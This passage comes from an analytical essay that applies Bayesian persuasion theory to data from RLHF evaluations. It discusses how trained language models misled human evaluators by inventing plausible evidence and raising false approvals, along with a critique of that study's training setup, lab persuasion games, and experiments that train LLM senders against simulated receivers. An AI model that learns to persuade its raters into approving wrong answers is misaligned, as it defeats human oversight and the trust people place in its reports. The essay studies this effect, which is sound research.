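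The false-approval rates also cover only questions that both models got wrong. This makes the comparison fair but excludes wrong answers to questions that the other model got right, so the rates aren't exactly *b*. The balanced sampling implies that each rate is based on about 100 questions, with a 95% margin of error of nine or ten points. An increase of 24 points is much larger than chance would produce. The correctness level at which the bound would break is less certain, and for the task-specific model it ranges from about 36% to 43%.

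The bound comes closer to failing the error test. With the task-specific reward, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of the trained model's answers. A calibrated rater with a 50% threshold can't be wrong more than half the time, whatever *p* is, because she would then do better by reversing every verdict.

However, the 50% limit applies to an evaluator's average error rate over all the answers she can't tell apart. Evaluators saw answers from both models without being told which model wrote them. Their average error rate across the two models was 50.7%, with a standard error of over two percentage points from about 500 verdicts. This is consistent with the limit, but evaluators did no better than a coin toss.

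The two models' answers looked different, which weakens this defense. The untrained model often contradicted itself or quoted irrelevant passages, while the trained one argued consistently and invented more plausible evidence. A calibrated rater must be right, on average, about any group of answers that share a feature she can see. If evaluators could recognize the more polished arguments, they should have noticed that polish was no sign of correctness, and the 58.5% would be a real failure of calibration. That figure is more than two and a half standard errors above 50%, before adjusting for weighting or repeated verdicts by the same people. Breaking down the verdicts by visible features of the argument would help settle this.

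A similar problem arises with the programming data. Wen and colleagues reweighted the 45.7% error rate to describe the models' usual output, whereas evaluators judged a balanced sample. This mismatch makes the rate seem to far exceed the limit if only 35% of programs are correct. If correctness stayed at 35% and the published false-approval rate held for all wrong programs, evaluators rejected about 42% of the correct programs, and their error rate in the balanced sample was about 45%, within the 50% limit. The error rate and *p* must both come from the mix of answers that the raters saw.

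The result of the test also depends on *t*. Wen and colleagues counted an answer as approved only if the evaluator chose at least 75% confidence. Taken literally, that makes *t* 75% and the ceiling on *b* one third for a half-correct sample. The rates for all three trained models exceed that ceiling, as do both starting rates on question answering, so on this reading evaluators were overconfident even before RLHF. But Wen and colleagues warn against treating the confidence levels as true probabilities, because their payments discouraged evaluators from admitting doubt.

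### The dispute over how the models were trained

Chandna and colleagues argue that flaws in the training setup produced much of the effect. On question answering, the code cut passages so short that 86–88% of examples, as judged by GPT-4o, no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models had no access to the passage at all. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward could not favor correct answers. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, about 98% of the model's answers were the same letter, A in some runs and B in others.

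They then gave a newer model and its reward model adequate passages, let the model reason before answering, and trained it with the general reward. Correctness rose from 49% to 72%. When they put the cuts back, correctness stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. For programming, they found that the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, though they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. They did not repeat the human evaluations.

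*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique, includes a reply in which the original team defends the design. They say that many companies can't afford to train on long texts, and that withholding the passage imitates raters who have no time to check it. Chandna and colleagues point out that the original paper didn't mention either choice.

The critique is mainly about how often ordinary training produces a system like this. The three tests still hold because they concern only how people judged the answers. However, the critique does affect which part of the bound matters in practice. If better training brings correctness to 72%, above the 50% threshold, the ceiling on *W* is the 28% of answers that are wrong.

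### Persuasion games in the laboratory

In a laboratory, experimenters can set the prior and the payoffs, so they don't have to guess *p* or infer *t* from a payment scheme designed for something else.

In *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022) had receivers guess whether a ball was red or blue when one ball in three was red. Receivers earned money for a right guess, and senders earned money whenever the guess was red. This is the rating game with *p* at 33% and *t* at 50%. The sender's best signal gets receivers to guess red two-thirds of the time, including for half of the blue balls.

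The experimenters set the probability that the sender's announced plan was binding at 20%, 80% or 100%. If it wasn't binding, the sender could revise it after the announcement. The partial-commitment calculation in the previous section shows that persuasion requires a probability of at least 50% with these numbers, so a sender free to say anything should persuade nobody at 20% and do as well at 80% as at 100%. In other sessions, senders could only reveal the true color or stay silent. Commitment should make receivers less informed in those sessions, because without it they can infer from silence that the ball is blue, whereas a committed sender can promise to stay silent about red balls and some blue ones.

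Commitment moved behavior in the predicted direction under both rules, but some senders acted as if it made little difference, so they revealed too much when they couldn't lie and too little when they could. Revealing more or less than the optimum makes a sender less persuasive, so actual approvals can fall well short of the bound.

Receivers may also depart from the model. *Bayesian Persuasion and Reciprocity* (Au and Li, 2018) allows for receivers who respond to how kindly the sender treats them. Such a receiver might refuse a barely persuasive signal out of resentment, even though following it would leave her no worse off. In a rating test, her threshold *t* would seem higher than her pay implies, which is another reason to measure *t* instead of deducing it from payoffs.

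### Language models as senders and receivers

Recent experiments use language models as both sender and receiver in the persuasion game. These experiments cost less than human studies and allow far more trials, but they can't show whether people are calibrated, because the receiver is simulated.

In *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) have models play a game between a professor who writes recommendation letters and a recruiter who reads them, as well as courtroom and policing games. Their method searches over prompts, such as instructions on how much detail a letter should give about the student's background, and leaves the models' weights unchanged. It alternates between finding better prompts for each side and computing an equilibrium among the prompts found so far.

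Li and colleagues report that the method reproduces the classic theoretical results. But the method builds in the theory's main assumptions, which are a form of commitment and a requirement that the receiver should want to follow the sender's recommendation. The agreement therefore shows that models can carry out the optimal signal in ordinary language when those assumptions are supplied.

The sender in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* has no such commitment. It argues for claims taken from debate datasets, and its score depends on how far the stated opinion of a receiver, also a language model, moves towards the claim. To check whether the receivers behaved plausibly, 45 people read 149 transcripts and assessed how the receiver's opinion changed over three rounds. They found the changes reasonable in direction and size, but nobody tried to persuade the readers.

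The same experiments trained a 3-billion-parameter sender with reinforcement learning, and its persuasion gains became comparable to those of much larger models. The receiver's weights stayed fixed throughout, so it was like the raters in the previous section who hadn't adjusted, and the larger gains don't show that the sender came closer to the concave closure. The three tests can't be run on this material either, because claims about controversial topics have no gold label.

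In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) ask how closely simulated receivers follow Bayes's rule. They took trials from the records of London's Old Bailey (1674 to 1913) and split each into separate pieces of evidence. A language model estimated the strength of each piece and which pieces overlapped, and human raters agreed closely with these estimates in a check. The researchers then showed the evidence to a simulated court in three rounds, starting with either the most or the least damaging pieces.

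Without special instructions, the larger models behaved roughly like Bayesians. Their beliefs rose with stronger evidence and depended only partly on its order. On trials with nearly independent evidence, their stated beliefs correlated moderately with the calculated ones, and the smaller models were noisier.

This is a drawback for simulating human raters, because people depart from Bayes's rule systematically. Cheng and colleagues therefore gave models the equations for several kinds of biased updating, including Grether's model and the conservative updating discussed earlier. Large models could follow the equations from a prompt alone, but small ones couldn't. Reinforcement learning cut the small models' errors in belief by 26.5% on equation settings that weren't in their training.

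They then trained small senders against these receivers. Senders trained on a mixture of biased and Bayesian receivers shifted beliefs by 2.5% to 12% more than senders trained only on Bayesian ones, and the advantage held when the receiver was GPT-5-mini. A developer who tested raters' defenses only against a sender trained on Bayesian receivers could therefore underestimate how persuasive a system might become. But GPT-5-mini is a simulated receiver, so measuring the effect on *b* would require human verdicts on answers with known labels.
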